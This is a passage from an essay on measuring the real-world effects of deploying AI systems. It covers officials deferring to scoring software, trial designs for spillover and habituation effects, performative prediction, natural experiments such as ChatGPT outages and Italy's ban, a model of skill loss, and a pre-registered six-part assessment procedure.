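The new results benefit people who use theorems. The harm falls mainly on mathematicians at the start of their careers, rather than on medallists, whose positions are secure. Universities could adapt by hiring people for their skill at explaining proofs and choosing good questions, as well as solving problems. If they are slow to do so and many young mathematicians leave, fewer people will understand the proofs, as the medallists fear, even if every theorem is true.

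### Officials who stop overruling the software

Public offices often let software score a case and leave the decision to an official. A benefits office, for example, might use scores to decide which claims to refuse, but let its staff overrule them. Over time, staff may overrule scores less often, because an official who disagrees has to write down her reasons and takes the blame if she is wrong, while accepting the score takes one click. As disagreements become rarer, managers may give each official more cases, which leaves less time to find mistakes. Staff who seldom judge cases themselves also get less practice.

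The software's accuracy would not reveal the change. In a made-up example, the office handles 1,000 claims a year, and the score is wrong in 50 of them.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong scores that officials correct | 40 | 10 |
| Correct scores that officials overturn | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong final decisions | 30 | 42 |

The software is 95% accurate in both years, but wrong decisions rise by 40%. If the office measures accuracy by how often officials agree with the score, measured accuracy rises from 94% to 98.8%, because officials overrule the score 12 times instead of 60.

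Fewer overrides can also be an improvement. Suppose that only 20 of the 60 overrides in the first year had been right. Officials would have corrected 20 wrong scores and overturned 40 correct ones, leaving 70 wrong decisions instead of the 50 the software would have made alone. If every mistake does equal harm, overruling the software helps only when officials are right more than half the time. An office therefore needs to know how often its overrides are right as well as how many there are.

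In field data on older scoring tools, people kept using their own judgment rather than steadily deferring to the tool. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where the software had displayed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Both tools were much simpler than current AI, and staff may find it harder to keep questioning a system that is right far more often.

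The evidence for a gradual decline in overrides is mostly conceptual. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used an AI model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents take on or assist with 2,078 work tasks. They added some real incidents, sorted the whole collection, and found that 21.3% of the scenarios involved a loss of workers' skills or of their ability to oversee the agent. In most of these, the AI assisted a person rather than replacing one. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 on average. But the 21.3% mainly reflects how often a model came up with the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

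Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, makes a more formal argument, also without data. Basir asks which situations an institution could reach through a long series of permitted steps. If one of them is unacceptable, such as one where oversight has worn away, then approving each step separately can't guarantee that the institution will avoid it. That is correct, and the benefits office is an example, since no single accepted score broke a rule. Basir also claims that a system that runs long enough will reach such a situation. That does not follow, because the chance of slipping further could shrink fast enough that it never does.

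Basir proposes building limits into the process itself, so that no series of permitted steps can lead to the unacceptable situation. For example, a benefits office could have the software withhold its score on every twentieth claim until an official has made her own decision. Staff would stay in practice, and the office would learn how often they disagree with the software. A careful review of those cases would then show whether the staff or the software is usually right. This would take some staff time. Without it, declining oversight would harm people whose claims the software wrongly refuses, and they would struggle to notice the trend because each of them sees only one decision.

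## Experiments that measure a whole deployment

In the Polish clinics and on Stack Overflow, AI arrived while other things were changing, which made its effects hard to isolate. Random assignment avoids that problem, but an ordinary randomized trial can still miss second-order effects or make harm to the comparison group look like a benefit of the AI.

An ordinary trial gives some people the AI, withholds it from others and compares their results. The difference measures the AI's effect only if each person's result depends on whether that person has the AI, and not on who else has it. Statisticians call this the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. It is reasonable for a blood-pressure pill, because one patient's pill does not change another patient's blood pressure.

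The effects of AI can pass between people. Pupils with a chatbot may share its answers with classmates in the comparison group, which makes the chatbot look less helpful than it is. Or the teacher may respond to better homework by setting harder work for everyone, which hurts the pupils without a chatbot and makes the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

Effects can also carry over from one decision to the next. For example, doctors who are used to AI may search less carefully without it, which lowers the human baseline.

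### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four estimands for effects that carry over from one decision to the next. In slightly simplified notation, let Y(past, present) be doctors' average result at a given time. "Past" is 1 if they had AI for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none, and "present" is 1 if they have it now and 0 if they do not.

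Suppose doctors who have never had AI get 70% of diagnoses right and would get 80% right when they first use it. Doctors who have always had it get 76% right with it and 64% when they first lose it.

| Effect | Definition | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | Always having AI with never having it | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Immediate, δ | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | Having AI for the first time with never having it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
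| Habituation, Δ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Always having had AI with having it for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling, λ | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Losing AI after always having it with never having it | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The global effect is the closest of the four to a whole-deployment assessment, and it always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A short trial on doctors new to the AI would measure the immediate gain of 10 points. A trial on doctors who already used it every day would compare 76% with 64% and measure a gain of 12 points, twice the real benefit.

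Hospitals can respond differently depending on which effects are negative. If AI makes doctors worse at first but better with experience, doctors need practice before using it on patients. If the benefit fades, doctors may be trusting the AI too much or ignoring it too often. Wang and Baiocchi recommend also interviewing the doctors, because researchers can't distinguish these explanations using the numbers alone.

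The skilling effect is defined only for the first decision after the AI is gone. A doctor who recovered her skill within a month would still show a loss, so researchers would have to keep following her to learn whether the loss lasted.

### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a *stepped double wedge*, which randomly assigns doctors to groups that gain or lose AI at different times. One group has AI throughout and another never has it. Some groups start without it and gain it in month 2, month 3 and so on, while the rest start with it and lose it on the same schedule.

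In month 3, some doctors are using AI for the first time and others have just lost access to it. Doctors who have not yet started can stand in for those who never use it, and doctors who have not yet stopped can stand in for those who always have it, so researchers can estimate all four effects from results in the same month. A sudden rise in workload like the one in the Polish clinics would affect every group, so it would not be mistaken for deskilling.

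Few trials measure these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, some participants used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases. An AI tool helped find the papers and extract the data, and one researcher checked its work, so the count could be slightly wrong.

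In 52 of the trials, chance decided separately for each decision whether a person had the algorithm's help. This gives people less experience with the algorithm than they would have after full deployment. Suppose that an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and that using it for every patient eventually makes doctors agree with it 20 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If they have it for only half their patients, agreement rises by about 10 points instead. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.9 points of correct decisions and removes 0.1, so the trial understates the long-run benefit by

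(20 − 10) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points

Accuracy improves in this example as doctors rely more on the AI, because the AI is usually right. If doctors instead learn to ignore a generally good AI after seeing its mistakes, the same kind of trial overstates the benefit.

The staggered design needs many more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision when the growth was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. If only the global effect matters, a small trial may therefore do better to randomise each decision, but that simpler design can't measure the other three effects without strong assumptions.

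The method also assumes that doctors do not affect one another. In a real hospital they discuss the software and compete for the same beds and laboratory tests. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that researchers may then have to randomise whole hospitals or groups of doctors.

### Assigning places, then people

*Two-stage randomisation* measures effects that pass between people. Researchers assign each town, school or hospital a share of people who will use the AI, then randomly choose those people. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) cites a proposal from 2000 for such experiments.

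*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that researchers do not need to know who influences whom inside a town if they assume that effects do not cross from one town to another. This assumption is called *partial interference*.

Suppose that half the people in each treated town use an AI system, and that researchers later measure everyone's performance on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Average score |
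|---|---|
| People in untreated towns | 70 |
| Non-users in treated towns | 66 |
| Users in treated towns | 72 |
| Everyone in treated towns | 69 |

An ordinary trial within the treated towns would compare users, who score 72, with non-users, who score 66, and show a benefit of 6 points. But users score only 2 points higher than people in untreated towns. The other 4 points come from harm to non-users, and the average score in the treated towns falls by 1 point.

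The effect on the whole town is pd + s, where p is the share of users, d is their lead over non-users in the same town, and s is the spillover on non-users. Here it is 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1. Spillover can also be positive. If non-users learned from users and scored 74 while users scored 76, the within-town comparison would show a benefit of only 2 points, even though the town's average had risen by 5.

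If d and s stayed constant, the town would break even with two-thirds of its people using the AI, but they may well change as use spreads. Software that helps people write job applications, for example, may give its users a large advantage when few applicants have it and none when everyone does. So researchers need towns where different shares of people use the AI, including some where everyone does. They can compare those only with untreated towns, because no non-users remain.

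*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests for whether people without a treatment do better or worse as more of those around them receive it. One version tests whether this effect, called spillover, is larger for any person than a limit the researchers set in advance. A regulator could use it to check whether a deployment harms non-users by more than a rule allows. The tests keep the risk of a false alarm at its stated level even in small trials, but small trials can still miss real harm.

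### Jobs found and jobs displaced

A French experiment with job counselling shows how much the two comparisons can differ. In 2007 and 2008, the government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been looking for stable work for months. The worry was that the graduates who got help would simply take jobs from other graduates.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, divided 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar markets. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible jobseekers to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer. The main analysis covered 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start.

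Eight months later, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same area. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas with no programme. People with an offer were only 0.3 points more likely to have one than people in areas with no programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By twelve months, even the advantage over people in the same area had disappeared.

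Only 43% of those offered counselling took it up, and the rest still faced competition from people who did. Crépon and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who received counselling. An ordinary comparison within the same areas would have shown a gain of 57 long-term jobs for every 1,000 of them. Compared with areas that had no programme, the estimated gain was 36. The treated areas also had about 2,300 people without counselling for every 1,000 with it, and those 2,300 lost an estimated 48 jobs, leaving a net loss of 12.

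That loss is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero or a small gain. The evidence of displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, reports that in very competitive job markets, people in programme areas who were not offered a place were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find long-term work than people in areas with no programme.

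The experiment could not show whether displacement grew with the share of people offered help. Eligible graduates made up on average 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of job. Raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all these job seekers who were offered it by only 9.5 points. Crépon and colleagues also had no data on the other 81%, some of whom may have lost jobs too. A trial of AI in hiring would have the same gap if it followed only the people eligible to use the tool.

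### AI trials in whole hospitals

Some recent AI trials have randomised whole hospitals. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reported a trial of 21,603 patients in 77 Chinese hospitals, 38 of which used AI to support stroke care. Patients in those hospitals had fewer new vascular events, such as another stroke, within three months than patients in the other 39.

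The result includes any influence doctors in the same hospital had on one another, which a trial randomising individual patients could have missed. But comparing hospitals with and without the software does not separate its immediate effect from the effect of doctors getting used to it, or show how they would perform if they lost it. NeuroNews International's *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports that the researchers do not know whether the improvement will last.

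A cluster-randomised trial does not always randomise whole sites. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The trial randomised clinicians, so those with and without the AI worked in the same clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

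If the Kenyan clinicians shared what they learned from the AI, the comparison would understate its benefit. A software error also temporarily gave some of the comparison group direct access to the AI. The two groups would have been easier to keep apart if each clinic had used only one method.

*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned British trial of AI for detecting fractures in emergency departments. For six months, three groups of hospitals will alternate between months with AI and months without it. Staff working without AI in the first month will not yet have used it in the trial, but those doing so in later months will have used it recently. Any resulting loss of skill would lower their results and make the AI look better.

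South Korean researchers plan to introduce an AI system at four hospitals on different dates to predict cardiac arrest (*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). Staggering the dates will help them separate the system's effects from changes that affect all four hospitals. But with only four hospitals, a new manager or a staff shortage at one could noticeably change the result.

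Randomising wards would provide more units, but doctors and patients move between wards. For this reason, *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* did not randomise them. It also did not randomise patients, because one patient's infection can spread to another. Instead, it compared the same hospital before and after it introduced AI, but the earlier period overlapped with the pandemic.

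### A trial in sixty hospitals

A larger trial could vary the share of users who have the AI and include a period without it. Suppose a health service wants to test software that suggests diagnoses in emergency departments. It could recruit 60 hospitals that share few doctors or patients and sort them into groups of three with similar size and results. Within each group, it would randomly assign one hospital to give the software to all its doctors, one to half of them and one to none.

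The hospitals would work this way for 21 months. In the final three months, ten of the 20 hospitals where every doctor had AI would switch it off, and ten of the 20 without it would introduce it for all their doctors. The early weeks of that period would give hospital-level estimates of all four effects. The hospitals where half the doctors had AI would show whether AI affected the patients of the doctors without it.

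The main outcome would be the number of serious diagnoses missed among all patients, not just those whose doctors had AI. Researchers would also count tests, admissions and waiting times, because software that finds more possible illnesses could fill beds that other patients need. They would report total harm per resident of the area as well as per visit, in case the AI changed how many people came. Every six months, all the doctors would diagnose recorded cases without AI, and researchers would check a sample of their disagreements with the software to see which was usually right.

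Switching the software off could endanger patients if doctors had come to depend on it. Wang and Baiocchi note that software can run silently and record the advice it would have given. During the final three months, the software could alert a senior doctor if it detected an emergency that the treating doctor appeared to have missed. Researchers would count every confirmed alert as a missed diagnosis, even if the patient came to no harm.

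Sixty hospitals may still be too few, because patients in one hospital share doctors and procedures. If their results have a correlation of only 0.01, then by the earlier formula for correlated errors, 2,000 patients in one hospital provide about as much information as 95 independent patients. Doubling the sample to 4,000 raises this only to 98, so adding hospitals is much more useful than adding patients to each hospital.

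With 20 hospitals in each group, the trial would have the equivalent of about 1,900 independent patients per group. If doctors normally miss a serious diagnosis in 5% of patients, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,900) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points. In the final three months, with only ten hospitals in each group, it would be 2.8 points. The trial could therefore miss a rise from 5% to 7% after doctors lost the software. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier results would improve precision, and the recorded cases would probably reveal a loss of skill sooner, because every doctor could diagnose the same ones.

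Rare harms would be even harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial like theirs would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

### Borders, updates and slow harm

Even a very large trial needs places that the AI does not affect. The French researchers had some reason to think their areas were separate, because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had moved to get it. Their results also held when they left out the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme shared borders. If some displacement crossed a border, the experiment would have underestimated it.

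Many effects of AI spread beyond the places where people use it. When programmers stop posting answers on Stack Overflow, readers everywhere lose them, including those in towns where nobody uses AI. A trial that compared towns with and without AI would miss this loss because it would affect both groups equally.

The AI itself may also change during a trial. Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation, and they note that language models violate this assumption by producing free text and adapting to the user. A hospital could keep the same version for two years, but by the end the results might apply to a product that nobody would buy. If the supplier updates the AI during the trial, the trial estimates the effect of access to whichever version is current.

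Staggered starts can partly separate the effects of an update and of experience. After an update, doctors who started a month ago and doctors who started a year ago would be using the same version. A difference between them would suggest that experience mattered, though some of the experienced doctors' habits could come from the old version.

Even with more sites and better timing, a trial can't measure harm that develops after it ends. A junior doctor who starts training during a two-year trial may not supervise others for many years. If she never learns to diagnose without AI, the harm may fall mainly on her future patients and trainees, long after researchers have recorded her hospital's results as an improvement.

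## Judging effects that experiments cannot reach

When an effect of AI is too slow or too widespread to test in a trial, evaluators have to rely on other evidence. They also have to decide which population to judge a system on, because using the system can change the people and events it deals with. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and so charges them a higher interest rate. The higher rate then makes default more likely.

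### Accuracy in a population the system has changed

Developers usually measure a model's *risk*, its average error, on a fixed population of cases. If θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case, ℓ for the size of the error and E for the average, then

R(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D

where D is the fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues define *performative risk* as the average error on D(θ), the population that results from using the model:

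PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Suppose an app predicts whether pupils will pass an exam. Without the app, 70% of one group would pass, and 30% of a second group of the same size. Teachers expect more of pupils with good predictions and less of the others, so a group's pass rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 that its prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 below. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equations for a biased coin.

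| App | Predictions | Pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on old results | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 0.210 |
| The same app in use | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Designed for the lowest performative risk | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

The first error is the ordinary risk, and the others are performative risks. The error falls at every step, while the gap between the groups grows from 40 percentage points to 53. The last app's predictions are exaggerated because exaggeration pushes the groups apart, which makes their results easier to predict. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a developer accepts less accurate predictions to make outcomes more predictable.

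A low performative risk therefore doesn't show that a deployment is doing good. An assessor could measure harm instead of prediction error, but two problems would remain. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework never considers a world in which nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, so it can't represent gradual deskilling.

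Data from a deployed system can mislead too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses hospital models that predict which patients will need readmission. If staff give those patients extra help and they stay well, retraining the model on the results can make it underestimate the risk to later patients who don't get that help.

### Outages, bans and staggered launches

In a *natural experiment*, some event, such as an outage, gives people AI or takes it away for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT's outages to study the stock market. According to Singapore Management University, where Cheng works, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023. But an outage shows how people behave when they suddenly lose a familiar tool, which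 may differ from how they would behave if it had never existed. Some investors may have waited for ChatGPT to come back.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same firms. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of code that Italian GitHub users produced, but the effects differed between experienced and less experienced users. The effect on less experienced users peaked after two days, so they may have quickly adjusted to the ban or found a way round it.

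A company that launches a tool in some countries before others creates a clearer comparison. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the change in the first three countries with the change in Australia. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the influence of anything that affected all four countries equally. It assumes that the four countries would have continued to follow similar trends without the tool, as they had before its launch.

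Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to the tool in those weeks. Access lengthened the median petition from 110 words to 164 and raised its reading level by about one and a half school grades. The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%. Independent raters judged petitions from people with access to be better written and more persuasive.

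The better writing did not bring petitions more support. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3). The true effect could be zero, but a large improvement is unlikely. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. The number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, so an influx of weak writers probably doesn't explain the result.

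Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI's petitions may have lacked local knowledge, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that people who put less effort into writing a petition may have done less to promote it. Petitions may also compete for the same readers, in which case improving all of them would help none. A comparison of whole countries would capture this effect, which a trial that randomised individual writers could miss.

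The comparison covers only eleven weeks, and an unusual event in Australia could have distorted it, though the results held when the researchers added New Zealand and India. Getting one comment or ten signatures is also weak evidence that a petition achieved anything.

Many AI systems become available almost everywhere at once, so researchers cannot make this kind of comparison. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports that researchers warn against treating ChatGPT's launch as a "clean natural experiment" for effects on jobs.

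### A model of lost skill

Researchers can also write down how they think an effect works and calculate where it would lead, as in the knowledge-collapse model. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people's ability, H, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no ability start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when average delegation, D̄, is high. The constants γ and δ set the strength of those two influences. Better AI leads people to delegate more, so they practise less and fall further behind it.

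Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of K. Average ability ended above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when it was 0.90. They therefore put the threshold for collapse at about 0.85.

They estimated the forgetting rate separately for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, using one figure for each:

β = −ln(1 − decline)/t

For the Polish colonoscopy study, Park and colleagues took a 21% relative decline over 12 weeks, which gives a decay rate of −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. A formula with one unknown can fit any such figure exactly, so the fit is no evidence for the model. Some of the figures also measure something other than lost ability. The 17% for education comes from the chatbot experiment with Turkish pupils, and reflects learning that never happened rather than forgetting. For aviation, Park and colleagues treated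 the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability.

They also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation. But scores differ much more between countries than they change over time, so a model that gave each country its own constant score might also do well. Students took all the tests before ChatGPT was released.

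The threshold of 0.85 depends on people's initial ability and how much they delegate at first. In the simulation, they began with an ability of 0.8 and delegated 10% of their tasks. With γ and δ equal, as in the baseline, delegation grows whenever K is greater than H − D̄, which was 0.7 at the start. In a separate calculation, people started with an ability of 0.95 and delegated 2% of their tasks, and their ability stayed near 1 for every K below 1.

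Park and colleagues also describe the loss as practically irreversible. They estimate that people with no ability left would need about 2,000 time units without AI to recover half of it. But in their equation, learning speeds up as ability returns. Solving it with α = 0.05 and no delegation gives

t = ln(102)/(0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92

At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegated everything would take about 150 units of time to lose 99% of their ability, so relearning is not especially slow in this model. People stay dependent because they keep delegating, and a school or an employer could change that.

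Park and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis with two testable predictions: unaided ability should drop suddenly as AI improves, and people who have lost most of a skill should fail to regain it when the AI is gone. The Norwegian doctors who did well after losing their software don't test the second prediction, because they had never lost much skill.

The first test is already possible. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold is right, unaided ability should now be falling steeply in fields where people can delegate most of their work. Researchers could check this by repeatedly testing people in those fields without AI.

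### A precedent in environmental accounting

Environmental researchers have long judged products in two ways, which differ much as blaming an AI system for particular harms differs from asking what its deployment changes. Both are forms of *life-cycle assessment*, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Ekvall explains in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that an *attributional* assessment estimates the share of the world's environmental burdens that belongs to a product, while a *consequential* assessment estimates how making and using the product changes those burdens. *Market information in life cycle assessment*, a Danish report from 2003, sums up the first as "Who shall we blame" and the second as "What will happen if we do or don't do this?"

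A factory's share of a country's emissions can differ greatly from the emissions it adds. Suppose that a country gets half its electricity from dams, which emit almost nothing, and half from gas plants, which emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A factory's share is 200 grams for each kilowatt-hour it uses. But if the dams already run at full capacity, any extra electricity must come from gas, so a new factory adds 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

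To make the consequential method usable, researchers needed data on the suppliers that would respond to a change in demand, rather than on the average supplier. They also needed a way to handle joint products, such as the milk and beef from a dairy farm. An attributional study divides the farm's emissions between the two. A consequential study counts all the emissions from producing more milk, then subtracts the emissions of any other beef production that the extra dairy beef replaces.

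Researchers also needed a rule for where to stop tracing effects, since almost every activity affects some other activity. *Market information in life cycle assessment* based its rule on how markets respond. A study includes an activity if a change in demand for the product is expected to change that activity.

People still disagree about when to use each method. Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues (2016), in *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD Handbook*, found that this leading international handbook contradicted itself on the question. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* proposes the modest remedy of requiring every study to state which method it uses. Consequential studies also depend on forecasts, so careful researchers may disagree about, for example, which power station would meet extra demand.

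AI assessors could adopt the same boundary rule. A robotaxi study would include bus services if robotaxis were likely to take their passengers, but it would not include every business that the bus drivers use. The assessors could check their forecasts with natural experiments, for example by comparing bus use in cities that admitted robotaxis at different times.

### Current proposals

CIRCLE, the framework from Schwartz and colleagues that separates a model's outputs from its later effects, also divides an evaluation into six stages. Each stage produces a document: a brief on what people in a particular setting care about, a design, a plan for running the tests, a summary of findings, advice for decision-makers and a plan for monitoring. In a hypothetical school, staff worry that teachers and pupils will rely too heavily on a chatbot. Evaluators define that worry in terms of behaviour they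 can observe, such as whether people still review the chatbot's material or leave decisions to it.

This is a sensible way to choose what to measure, and it lets teachers help decide before engineers have settled on the tests. But none of the guiding questions for the six stages is about what would have happened without the AI. A school could follow every stage, record that pupils relied heavily on the chatbot, and still not know whether they were learning less because of it.

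*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that plans to run such studies on a large scale. It is building a "testing sandbox", where large online panels use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks, and a "metrics hub" to turn the results into regular indicators. Schwartz and Waters compare current AI tests to clinical trials and want to add something like epidemiology, which follows what happens in everyday life. Shared panels should be cheaper than separate studies by every organisation. But set tasks done online can't show whether a hospital's staff have lost a skill or a bus route has closed. To study those effects, FRAME would need the long studies across many workplaces that Schwartz and Waters also recommend.

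Few developers publish much evidence even on simpler questions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no information) to 3 (a full account) on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out, while an outside study was usually included because it covered one of the subjects.

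Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content, and reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after 2023. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulators. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority from their study because those depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on every subject without having studied most of what a whole-deployment assessment covers.

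### A procedure in six parts

An assessor can make a claim about a whole deployment testable by writing down six things before launch. Suppose a school authority wants to give every pupil a chatbot and is worried about how it will affect their mathematics.

| Part | What the authority might write |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The same pupils without a school chatbot, though many would use one at home |
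| Causal path | Pupils ask for answers, practise less and then do worse unaided |
| Indicator | Average score out of 100 on a test without AI |
| Time horizon | Two school years, with a test every term |
| Threshold for action | If scores are at least 3 points below the comparison schools for two terms running, switch to a chatbot that only gives hints |
| Clearing result | After two years, the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points |

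The authority could create the comparison by giving the chatbot to some schools two years later than others. It can also use the causal path to look for trouble before exam results change. If usage records show that pupils hardly ever ask for answers, this particular harm is unlikely and the authority can skip most of the testing. On Change.org, the AI tool led to better writing, but better writing did not lead to more support.

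The part assessors are most likely to leave out is the result that would clear a system, and without it the system can remain under suspicion forever. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough to clear it. If the estimated loss is 1 point but the interval runs from a loss of 6 to a gain of 4, the study was too small to clear the chatbot. If the interval runs from a loss of 1.8 to a loss of 0.2, the chatbot probably does a little harm, but less than the authority had decided to tolerate. The authority should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is still unclear after two years, such as keeping the chatbot and testing it annually.

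*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. A government that had set its limit at 5% could have concluded that chatbots had not caused a large early fall in earnings, and cleared them on that one indicator. It could not have concluded anything about later years, and employers were already reorganising tasks around AI.

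### Objections

Schwartz and Waters call AI deployments "wicked problems" because their causes and effects are widely scattered and keep influencing one another. Assessing them could go on forever, since an opponent can always suggest another harm. Requiring a causal path for each suspected harm, and a result that would clear the deployment of it, limits this. Someone who can't say what evidence would settle their worry should not be able to delay a deployment over it. But an assessment limited this way will miss harms nobody thought of. Broad monitoring of complaints, accidents and exam results could catch some of them. An unexpected change would be a reason to start a new assessment, but it would not prove that AI was responsible.

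Assessors also disagree about what counts as harm. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that no list of social impacts is widely accepted. Two parents may disagree about whether pupils need to solve equations by hand, but both can accept the same measurement of whether pupils can still do it. Assessors should report each indicator separately, and elected or otherwise accountable people should set the thresholds, because setting a threshold means deciding how much of one good to give up for another. A per-use comparison also involves value judgements, such as whether to hold robotaxis to the standard of an average driver or a careful one.

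A related worry is that "safety" could come to mean anything a regulator dislikes. It would be a serious problem if an agency used its power to ban dangerous products just because petitions had started to sound alike. A reasonable limit is to call an effect a safety matter only if people would call it one when something other than AI had caused it. A doctor who misses an emergency because she is out of practice endangers her patient, whether or not AI is the reason she is out of practice. Petitions that all sound alike may be bad for public debate, but they aren't unsafe, and an assessor can report them under another heading.

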